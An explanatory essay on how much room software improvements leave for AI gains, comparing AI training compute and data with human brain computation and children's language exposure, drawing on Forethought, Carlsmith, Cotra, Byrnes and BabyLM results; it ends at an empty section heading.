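# How large software-driven gains in AI could be, and what human learning shows

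## What counts as a software gain, and how its size is expressed

Software progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement that comes from better learning algorithms, better training data or better ways of using a finished system, rather than from more computing power. AI systems would still become more capable this way if the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, but nobody knows by how much. The best-known estimates come from researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, who in 2025 put the room for improvement at very roughly a factor of a trillion. They use human learning as a benchmark, asking how much less efficiently AI systems learn than people do, and then how far people fall short of the best learning that any software could achieve.

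A factor of a trillion means little until one knows what it multiplies.

### Computation and effective compute

The AI systems are mostly large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, developers feed it text split into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. A training program adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The counts are very large and vary widely between systems, so researchers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000, and 12 OOMs is the factor of a trillion mentioned above. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, which simplifies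 long calculations but makes it easy to forget how big the numbers are.

Training efficiency means how little computation it takes to bring a system to a given level of capability. Runtime efficiency means how little computation the finished system needs for a given piece of work, such as answering a question. The two are only loosely linked. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, infer that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency. They base this on DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which worked out how best to divide training computation between model size and data. Sample efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs, is separate from both, since a learner can need few examples but a lot of computation.

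To put software and hardware on one scale, researchers use effective compute. It is usually defined, as in *The least understood driver of AI progress* from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, as the computation actually used multiplied by the gain in efficiency over some reference software. Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. Someone then finds a way of filtering the training data that lets a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP produce an equally good system, which makes the software five times as efficient. If the laboratory still uses 10²⁵ FLOP, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the old software would have needed to produce the same system. A second discovery that doubles efficiency brings the total gain to tenfold, or one OOM. Forethought's trillion means that, on the same chips, the best possible software would do what the reference software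 could do only with a trillion times the computation.

The unit works only if the old software could, in principle, have matched the new software's performance by being scaled up. If a new approach does something the old one could not do at any scale, the gain has no finite value in this unit. Davidson and Houlden explicitly leave such radical shifts out of their model.

### What goes into "software"

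Davidson and Houlden define "software" broadly to include algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), scaffolding (the programs and tools that developers build around a model) and techniques that use more computation when a model answers. OpenAI's o1, for example, used more computation by reasoning at length before it replied.

Data is the awkward item on that list. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one commenter pointed out that much recent progress came from using up the existing text on the internet and in most books, and that automated researchers could not find another stock of text like it, however many of them there were. Tom Davidson, the paper's first author, agreed that careless treatment of data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He also thought that internet text teaches AI systems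 real-world tasks rather badly, so large amounts of AI labour might produce much better training material. The treatment of data matters for the size of the total, because Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what people usually call algorithmic progress.

Another commenter disliked combining so many things into one number, and wanted at least to keep efficiency separate from quality. The objection has some merit. As Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* explains, a developer can use the same software gain to get more copies of a system, faster copies or smarter ones, and these are hardly interchangeable. Davidson and Houlden use two scales. They assume that training efficiency doubles about every six months. In their simulations, however, they measure software in equivalents of extra parallel copies, and on that scale it doubles every three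 months, because they judge better capability to be worth more than a larger number of copies. They estimate the distance to the limits in units of training efficiency.

They also convert OOMs into years. Effective compute for training has lately grown about tenfold a year, so they treat 6 OOMs as six years of progress. But that tenfold growth combines hardware and software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits it into a 4.2-fold yearly growth in computation and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. At threefold a year, software alone takes about two years to gain one OOM.

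### Downward and upward gains

Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation (a downward gain) or greater capability with the same computation (an upward gain). To express an upward gain in the same units, we estimate how much computation the old software would have needed to reach the new capability. The fivefold example above assumed that the downward and upward gains were equal.

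On a graph with training computation in OOMs along the bottom and capability up the side, each generation of software is a rising line. If the new line is parallel to the old one, the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere, so the upward and downward gains are equal. If the new line is steeper, the two gains differ. In an invented example, the new software gains one and a half times as much capability from each OOM of computation as the old. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it reaches a level for which the old software would have needed 10²⁶, so the upward gain is 2 OOMs. To match what the old software did with 10²⁴ FLOP, the new software needs about 10²²·⁷ FLOP, so the downward gain is only 1.3 OOMs, a factor of about 20. The lines cross at 10²⁰ FLOP, below which the new software is no better than the old.

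In at least one important case, a real software gain does grow with compute. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared a modern Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These training runs are tiny by current standards, and it is uncertain how far the pattern extends.

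There is also a more basic reason to expect downward gains to run out first. A system that can answer questions about medicine has to store a good deal of medical knowledge, which takes some parameters and some training. Davidson and Houlden give the extreme example that a basic calculator will never perform as well as a top human expert. A capable system therefore has a minimum size, which limits how far today's systems can be shrunk. No one has identified a comparably close limit on capability at fixed computation, though this is only weak evidence that the limit is high.

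The asymmetry can also run in the opposite direction. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a nearly pure downward gain, because it does not help anyone build something better than the best large model they already have. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of the computation to train. That looks like a gain of 1.5 OOMs, but the figure omits the computation used to train the larger model.

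This affects how to read the historical record, because most measurements are of downward gains. Researchers pick a level of performance and track how the computation needed to reach it falls. Davidson and Houlden had cited one such record as a reason to doubt very large totals. Epoch found that the computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and it did not find much larger gains over any period. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this was downward progress, where one would expect less room for improvement. Davidson replied that he had not appreciated this point, that it weakened his argument against a high upper bound, and that he knew of no data on upward gains.

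He did suggest a way to get some, which is to train the best possible model today with the computation used for GPT-3, then work out how much computation the old methods would have needed to match it. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which took the same amount of computation to train and does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Using the trend for earlier GPT models to convert the difference in scores into computation gives an improvement of two- to fivefold a year. Over the five years or so between the two releases, that compounds to between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, or at most about 3.5 OOMs. The estimate relies on one pair of models and one test, and test scores may overstate the ability of newer models whose developers optimized for the tests.

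### The estimate as a sum of two gaps

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designed a better one. The modern version that needs the least physical equipment is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that this process could sustain itself. This raised the question of how far it could go before reaching effective limits, where no practicable change to the software would improve performance on the given hardware.

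For chips, physics supplies part of the answer. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and from it Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) derives about 6 OOMs of possible improvement in computation per joule, leaving aside exotic reversible designs. Software has no such law. What it does have is a working example of a very efficient general learner, the human brain, and Forethought's method is to measure the distance to that example and then guess at the distance beyond it:

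room for software = (AI training to human learning) + (human learning to effective limits)

Forethought published the March 2025 note as rough work for feedback, and Davidson and Houlden's fuller paper followed in August. Both use the same calculation, but the note starts from a then-hypothetical "GPT-6" and the paper starts from ASARA, its term for an AI system that can fully automate AI research.

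| | Forethought, March 2025 | Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed training computation | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| AI training to human learning | about 5 OOMs | 2–6 OOMs |
| Human learning to effective limits | 4–10 OOMs | 4–10 OOMs |
| Total | 9–15 OOMs, midpoint 12 | 6–16 OOMs, midpoint 11 |

The near-agreement of 12 and 11 does not confirm either total, because both rely on the same estimate of the larger gap. The note took its 4–10 from Davidson and Houlden's work. The companion essay by Davidson and colleagues gives about 12 OOMs in its body, as 5 plus 7, and about 13 in its summary, which suggests that they treat the number as approximate. The totals of 12 and 11 cover only training efficiency, and Forethought expects other kinds of software gain to add somewhat to them.

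The first gap is between two things that exist, an AI training run and a human life, although the computation in a brain is hard to count. The second is between human learning and a better kind of learning that has no existing example. Davidson and Houlden estimate its size by listing ways in which learning could improve on the human case, from better teaching material to better learning rules, and multiplying together their guesses for each.

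Direction also matters when adding the two gaps. The first gap compares the training computation of two learners that Davidson and Houlden assume to be equally able, so it is a downward measurement, of less computation for the same capability. They describe the OOMs in the second gap as upward, meaning more capability from the same computation, yet its largest item is an estimate of how much less computation would match a brain's performance. Adding the gaps is legitimate if the lines on the graph are parallel. The upward room is larger than the sum if better software has steeper lines, and smaller if it has flatter ones.

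A smaller oddity is that the authors add the two low ends and the two high ends, then treat every total from 6 to 16 OOMs as equally likely. If the two gaps were independent and each evenly spread over its own range, totals near the middle would be more likely, and the chance of more than 14 OOMs would be about 8% rather than the paper's 20%. Given how little anyone knows about the second gap, the paper's wider spread is probably the better choice.

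### Other ways to estimate the room

One alternative is to extrapolate measured progress. This method uses real systems and can show how fast software has improved, and perhaps whether the improvement is slowing, but not where it will stop. At threefold a year, 12 OOMs would take 25 years, and at tenfold a year, 12 years, but either pace is compatible with a ceiling at 5 OOMs or at 50. The pace is also poorly known. Across the studies that Epoch AI collected, the error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. If part of the measured gain appeared only because developers kept scaling up their training runs, as the Transformer experiments suggest, that part would not continue at the same rate on fixed hardware.

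The other alternative is to ask experts. They can name sources of improvement that no trend line would reveal, and say which look large. But they have no experience of software near its limits, so there is nothing to check their numbers against. Forethought's method has the same problem, because much of its estimate of the second gap came from interviews. Davidson explained on LessWrong that he had asked various people how learning might improve beyond the level of the brain, and by how much, and then asked others to review the answers. A commenter asked why the allowance for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm was 3- to 30-fold and could not be 300-fold, or 3 million. Davidson conceded that this item was "especially ungrounded" and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in his simulations. He still thought the interviews had been informative, since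 they might have turned up no large improvements but turned up several, and he guessed that another week of research and interviews could make the estimate substantially better.

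## The computation in a human lifetime as a yardstick for AI training

The gap between AI training and human learning can be estimated without interviews. It is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) by which the computation used to train an AI system exceeds the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up and become an expert. Davidson and Houlden put the human side at 10²⁴ FLOP, as Forethought had in the March 2025 note. That figure comes from multiplying about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by about 10⁹ seconds, or just under 32 years.

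The number of years assumed makes little difference to the total. Counting learning only to age 16 rather than 32 would lower it by 0.3 OOMs, and excluding sleep would lower it by another 0.2. Almost all the uncertainty is in the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which can't be measured directly because brains do not perform floating-point operations.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

The 10¹⁵ figure comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, one of which he trusted more than the others.

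That method counts signals between brain cells. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thought it most plausible that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. A simple model of how one spike affects the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 in case the reality is more complicated. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. This range would also allow 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. The top end is enough for a more detailed electrical model than he expected many computational neuroscientists to think necessary.

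It is easy to get the spike rate wrong in this estimate. Several earlier estimates assumed 10 or 100 spikes per second, which would raise the answer by an order of magnitude or more. Learning is another possible source of error, because experience changes synapses and a simulation has to compute those changes too. Carlsmith required his simulated brain to be able to learn a new task, so his range is meant to include the compute needed for learning. That makes the range more suitable as a measure of lifetime learning, though he called this compute a significant source of uncertainty.

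The other three methods are rough checks. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's own summary, gives their results. One method takes a part of the brain that computers can imitate and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs 10⁹ calculations per second, which scales to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells use far more computation, and scaling from those gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Estimates based on the retina therefore differ by up to 8 OOMs, depending on what one thinks the retina does. Another method starts from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, an ideal computer using that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. The last method, which Carlsmith did not vet, infers computation from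 how fast the brain moves information. One version gives 10¹⁴ or less, and another gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is an under 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also thought the arguments for figures below his main range were stronger than those for figures above it.

The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is the computation that would probably suffice to run an artificial copy of the learner for 30 years, not a measurement of what human learning uses. Carlsmith compared his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge to see whether you have enough for a new one. The count gives a sufficient number of bricks, but not the minimum. If a copy could run on less computation, the gap is larger than the subtraction suggests.

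### The size of the gap

The table carries Carlsmith's range through to the total, for the two amounts of AI training that Davidson and Houlden and Forethought assumed.

| Brain, FLOP per second | Lifetime learning, FLOP | Gap if AI training takes 10²⁸ FLOP | Gap if AI training takes 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 6 OOMs | 7 OOMs |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 4 OOMs | 5 OOMs |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
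| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | −2 OOMs | −1 OOM |

Davidson and Houlden give a range of 2 to 6 OOMs, and say that it reflects uncertainty about both the brain and the AI. But the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is enough to produce that whole range. If the training run could also be ten times larger or smaller than they assume, the range becomes 1 to 7. As the last row shows, the gap might not exist. If matching a brain took more than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a human lifetime would contain more computation than the 10²⁸ FLOP run, and people would be the less efficient learners by this measure.

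The numbers for AI training are assumptions too. Davidson and Houlden call their estimate a "very toy calculation". Forethought reached 10²⁹ by assuming that training computation would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The same subtraction gives smaller numbers for real systems. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is a tenth of a human lifetime. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ by Epoch AI's figure, or 0.4 OOMs more than a lifetime. Despite these small differences, the models learned much less efficiently than people, because neither could do an expert's job after using about a lifetime's worth of computation with the software of the day.

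The retrospective uses an Epoch estimate that training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold growth given earlier. Extrapolating from PaLM at these two rates for four years gives between 4 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, which is 2.6 to 2.9 OOMs above the computation in a human lifetime. This projection starts from a single 2022 model, so a published figure for a 2026 system would be better evidence. If the trend continues, a 10²⁸ FLOP run is around two years off and a 10²⁹ FLOP run three or four.

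The projection does suggest a minimum for the gap. The retrospective describes 2026 as still before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. If training runs of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP have not produced an all-round match for human experts, ASARA will probably take more compute than that. The gap when it arrives would then be at least about 3 OOMs on the central estimate of the brain's computation. It could still be smaller if better software lets a later run succeed with less compute.

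### What if the AI costs more to run than a brain?

Davidson and Houlden also assume that ASARA, once trained, matches a human expert per unit of computation. An AI running on 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would then do as much work in an hour as a human expert. They need an assumption like this because comparing the computation used by two training processes makes sense only if both produce the same thing.

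It fits the rest of their scenario fairly well. They describe 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 900,000 experts at normal speed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per expert, the AIs would need 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in total. Chips with that capacity would finish a 10²⁸ FLOP training run in about four months, so a company able to train ASARA could also run roughly that many AIs. But if each AI needed 100 times the brain's computation, the same chips would support the equivalent of only 9,000 experts.

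How this would change the gap depends on what counts as equal capability. If the AI only has to be able to do the work, the gap stays at 4 OOMs, or 10,000 human lifetimes of computation. If it also has to match a human expert's output per unit of computation, the gap is larger, because the AI uses a hundred times as much computation as the expert for the same work. By Davidson and Houlden's rule linking training and runtime efficiency, a hundredfold shortfall at runtime is equivalent to 2 to 4 OOMs of training efficiency, so the gap could be as much as 6 to 8 OOMs. That is an upper figure, because software that reduces the computation needed for training usually reduces the computation needed at runtime too, so one improvement would make up part of both shortfalls. If the AI instead needed only a tenth of the brain's computation, the same rule would cut the gap to 2 or 3 OOMs.

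The estimate of the brain's compute affects the calculation in two ways. Suppose the brain uses only 10¹³ FLOP per second, while ASARA uses 10¹⁵. Human lifetime learning then takes 10²² FLOP rather than 10²⁴, which widens the gap with AI training to 6 OOMs, and the AI also uses 100 times as much compute as the brain at runtime. The published range of 2 to 6 OOMs accounts for the lower lifetime figure but not for the AI's lower efficiency at runtime.

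### Cotra's lifetime anchor

The yardstick is older than the Forethought estimates and originally had a different purpose. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used it in a 2020 draft report to forecast when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, using several biological benchmarks, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs while growing to adulthood. Another anchor, which is far larger, is the computation performed over the course of evolution.

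Cotra multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor for how much less efficient human-made learners might be than brains, with a central value of 1,000. This gave 10²⁷ FLOP, and the median rose to about 10²⁸ after she discounted the very low values as already refuted by experience. Her factor of 1,000 is, in effect, an earlier guess at the gap between AI training and human learning, which she put at 3 OOMs and Davidson and Houlden put at 4. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She put 65% on anchors that combine the brain's computation per second with the way neural networks' need for data grows with their size. Those anchors have medians from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP.

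One of her two main reasons was that the lifetime figure did not fit what was known about neural networks. To train a transformative system with that little computation, developers would need a model that used only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP for each second of experience, at least 1,000 times less than the central estimate for a brain. They would also have to train it on problems where feedback comes within about ten seconds. She thought the first condition quite unlikely and the second somewhat unlikely, since the benefits of many important abilities may become clear only over much longer periods.

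Her other reason was economic. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar had already used 10²³. Many companies could have paid that much for a transformative system, but none had produced one. Cotra was asking about existing methods, and this is good evidence that the software of 2019 could not turn a lifetime of computation into a human-level mind. It is no evidence that better software couldn't. If software still has a lot of room to improve, we would expect runs of this size to have failed in 2019.

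Cotra's anchors have held up better than her assumption about software progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's later data showed efficiency tripling each year. At her rate, software alone would take 35 years to make up 4 OOMs, compared with a little over eight at Epoch's rate.

### Byrnes's case for brain-like algorithms

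Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thought Cotra had dismissed the lifetime anchor too quickly. His *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, written a year after her report, explores what would follow if human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand, and that nobody has worked out yet. He did not claim to be confident in all of these assumptions.

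If this is true, Cotra's two main reasons become much weaker. The law relating a neural network's size to the data it needs may not hold for a different kind of algorithm. And although companies could have afforded the training run, they could not have run an algorithm that nobody knew.

Byrnes also objected to the factor of 1,000. Cotra had supported it partly by noting that artificial versions of things found in nature tend to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy to operate and 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture. But Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate of what a computer would need. On Byrnes's rough numbers, a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second draws about 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Adding another factor of 1,000 for the inefficiency of human engineering would raise this to 200 megawatts and count the same inefficiency twice. Byrnes seems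 right, at least for the hardware. But Cotra also argued that many existing models need far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. On that point, Byrnes relies on his assumption that the new algorithm would learn from as little data as people do.

He went further and argued that the factor should be well below 1. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to get the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He thinks simulating neurons is wasteful in the same way. Some circuits of neurons only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer who knew this could replace 30 simulated neurons with one line of code for a sine wave. On this view, human-like learning needs at most 10²⁴ FLOP.

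In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes narrowed Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second, and called 10¹⁴ FLOP per second "a very conservative upper bound" on what AGI would need. That is close to the speed of a single high-end gaming card, the RTX 4090. One reader accepted the spike count but objected to the comparison, because spikes are sparse, scattered events and graphics chips handle neural circuits very differently from brains. A chip reaches its rated speed on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, so it might manage far fewer useful operations on a faithful copy of a brain. Byrnes does not propose a faithful copy, so the saving depends on an algorithm that no one has written down.

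In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) extended the claim from running such a system to training it, guessing that something like one consumer gaming card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. An RTX 4090 performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year and 8 × 10²² in 30 years, which makes the gap from ASARA's 10²⁸ 5 to 6.6 OOMs instead of 4. But some of the extra gap would come from dropping constraints that biology imposes on the brain. Davidson and Houlden already count those savings in the gap between human learning and the effective limits, so combining Byrnes's figure with their full estimate of that gap would count them twice.

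His main evidence is that the brain exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, looks to him like a largely uniform learning system that starts out nearly random, and its design has to fit into a fairly small genome. People later invented farming and science with no change to that design.

Some readers thought the cortex might work much like a Transformer, in which case the missing parts lie elsewhere in the brain and developers could add them to existing models. One pointed out that several different network designs now perform about as well as Transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that design matters less than scale. Another replied that these designs have so much in common that they could all share the same limitation. A further objection was that the brain's algorithm could consist of, say, 20 separate inventions. Evolution works in small steps, so each was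 presumably useful before the next appeared. Engineers might then find them one at a time, and the first human-level systems could be very expensive to run.

The disagreement affects how developers could close the gap more than whether it exists. If the brain and the Transformer work on similar principles, ordinary software progress might gradually make up the 4 OOMs. If Byrnes is right, refinements to neural networks could stall well short of human efficiency, and closing the rest of the gap would require a different algorithm, the kind of radical change that Davidson and Houlden leave out of their model. One reader saw no reason to expect the brain's learning algorithm to be found within ten years, since neuroscientists have long looked for it without success. Another replied that experiments using a human lifetime's worth of computation have only recently become cheap, and estimated that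 a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $200,000.

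## How much data people and AI models need to learn

People learn from about 5 orders of magnitude fewer words than AI models do, a larger gap than the 4 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden estimate for computation. The gap in words is often treated as the clearest sign that today's training methods are wasteful, but its size depends heavily on how one corrects for two problems with the comparison. A word count leaves out everything a child learns by looking and touching, and it compares a child learning one language with a model whose training text covers a large part of what people have written.

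### Words heard and words read

A common estimate is that young children hear about 13,000 words a day. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) calculates that this comes to roughly 19 million words in the first four years. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) gives 10 to 33 million words by age three for American children. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) gives 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with an approximate maximum of 30 to 40 million by age three.

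The figures are rougher for older children. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) gives a rate of 10 million words a year, which would bring a child to 100 million words by age ten. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the average college-aged person's total at about 350 million words.

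Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens and the later Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. An English token is around three-quarters of a word, so these training sets hold about 11 to 30 trillion words, or 30,000 to 300,000 times a person's total. The companies with the strongest models mostly don't publish these numbers. However, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, also puts the leading models of that time at tens of trillions of tokens.

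*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller gap of 3 or 4 OOMs, which fits older models such as Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers trained later models such as Llama 4 on more text because text was cheap and because a small model trained for longer costs less to run than a larger model of equal ability, not because models had become worse learners. The ratio of a model's training data to a person's is therefore an upper limit on the gap in how much data they need, but only for tasks the model can do as well as a person.

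### Whether to count what a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2024 talk that children aren't short of data. He estimated that 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, deliver about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes over the 16,000 hours a child is awake in the first four years. He took the text used to train a large model to be 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By his count, a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data as the model.

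This result depends on where one counts the data. A LessWrong post, *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, counted it at the retina, where 130 million light-sensitive cells each send ten signals a second. With the other senses included, the total over 30 years is about 159 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or nearly 32,000 trillion tokens at five bytes each. Commenters pointed out that the retina discards nearly all of the visual data before it reaches the optic nerve, which carries an estimated 1 to 10 million bits per second. After allowing for sleep, that rate gives about 16 to 160 trillion tokens of visual data in 30 years.

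The same rates would reduce LeCun's estimate of the visual data a four-year-old has received to between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes. Forty trillion tokens of text, at his figure of 2 bytes per token, come to 8 × 10¹³ bytes. The child's total would then be smaller than the text's instead of larger, though the two are close at the higher rate.

Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), thinks the amount of raw sensory data is a meaningless measure because so much of it is repetition. Someone looking at a computer screen in a quiet room receives millions of bits a second but could have predicted almost all of them. He notes that image models use only a few hundred or a thousand tokens per picture, and that quite small networks can learn to handle pictures. At that number of tokens per picture, a child who saw an entirely new picture every second would have received about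 200 billion tokens by age 12, roughly a hundredth of a current text corpus. Real scenes usually change more slowly than that, which would lower the total, but the estimate also leaves out motion.

His other argument is that the quantity of sensory data doesn't explain why people learn quickly, because lacking a sense isn't a severe intellectual handicap. Blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, even where their language skills suffer. Vision makes up about 97% of sensory data in the LessWrong post, so by that count a person blind from birth has had about a thirtieth of a sighted person's data.

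That seems to rule out bytes as the measure, but it doesn't show that children learn from words alone. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and gets answers from people, and hears words while doing so. A text-only model can connect words only to other words. It is unclear whether richer experience would help a model much. Branwen reports that adding images to training has not greatly changed the rate at which models improve with more data, and that training on robotics data has not carried over to other tasks. If the comparison counts what a child sees, it should also count the images and video that today's models are trained on.

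### Models trained on a child's share of words

A more direct test is to give a model about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a mixture that includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can use other text. In the third round, the organisers also limited repetition, so a model could train on at most 1 billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller, counting repeats (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

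The usual grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares models' results on the test. The best model in that comparison, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and the pooled judgements of 20 adults score 96%.

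Children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. A model trained on twice as many words scores within a few points of an individual adult, so most of the gap between people and models on this test is gone.

There are reasons not to make too much of this. GPT-BERT won the 2024 round, which let entrants repeat their data as often as they liked, whereas a child hears each sentence once. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard for the 2026 round was 80.75% in early May. BLiMP also seems to be a poor measure of how much extra data helps. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the small models did about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on vastly more text. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the small models scored below both Llama and people.

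They also do badly on the grammar that linguists find most interesting. To turn "the boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who went by word order alone would move "is", the first auxiliary verb, and get "is the boy who sleeping can swim?" Children very rarely make this mistake. The models in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained on 8.5 million words from recordings of talk with children, favored questions that followed the word-order rule. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models barely beat chance on such questions with any training set up to 100 million words.

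World knowledge is weaker still. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten entries from the leaderboard for the 10-million-word track of the 2026 round, as of 8 September. On a test of everyday physical sense, these entries scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would score 37.5%. The team's own entry had the highest average over nine measures, 42.25, and the best entry from another team had 41.80. These results are not final, since the workshop takes place in late October (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Progress with a fixed number of words has been slow in the larger track too. In the 2025 round, no entry there beat the average score of the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline.

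Frank's study suggests that children gain their advantage over AI models as they get older, when each word they hear counts for more. He fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. An exponent in the model sets how fast a child's evidence about words builds up with age. If it equals 1, every word counts the same at whatever age the child hears it. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With an exponent of 11, evidence grows about 2,000-fold each time a child's age doubles, so later words count for far more than earlier ones. For example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can learn "ibex" on one trip to the zoo.

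Frank then trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Their exponents clustered around 1. Some of the children's acceleration must come from maturing brains and better control of speech, since parents reported the words their children said. But Frank also thinks children learn to learn, by using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. Language models can do something similar, but apparently only with much more text. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism for it develops after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 20 to 40 times as much text as the larger BabyLM track allows.

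### Models trained on one child's view

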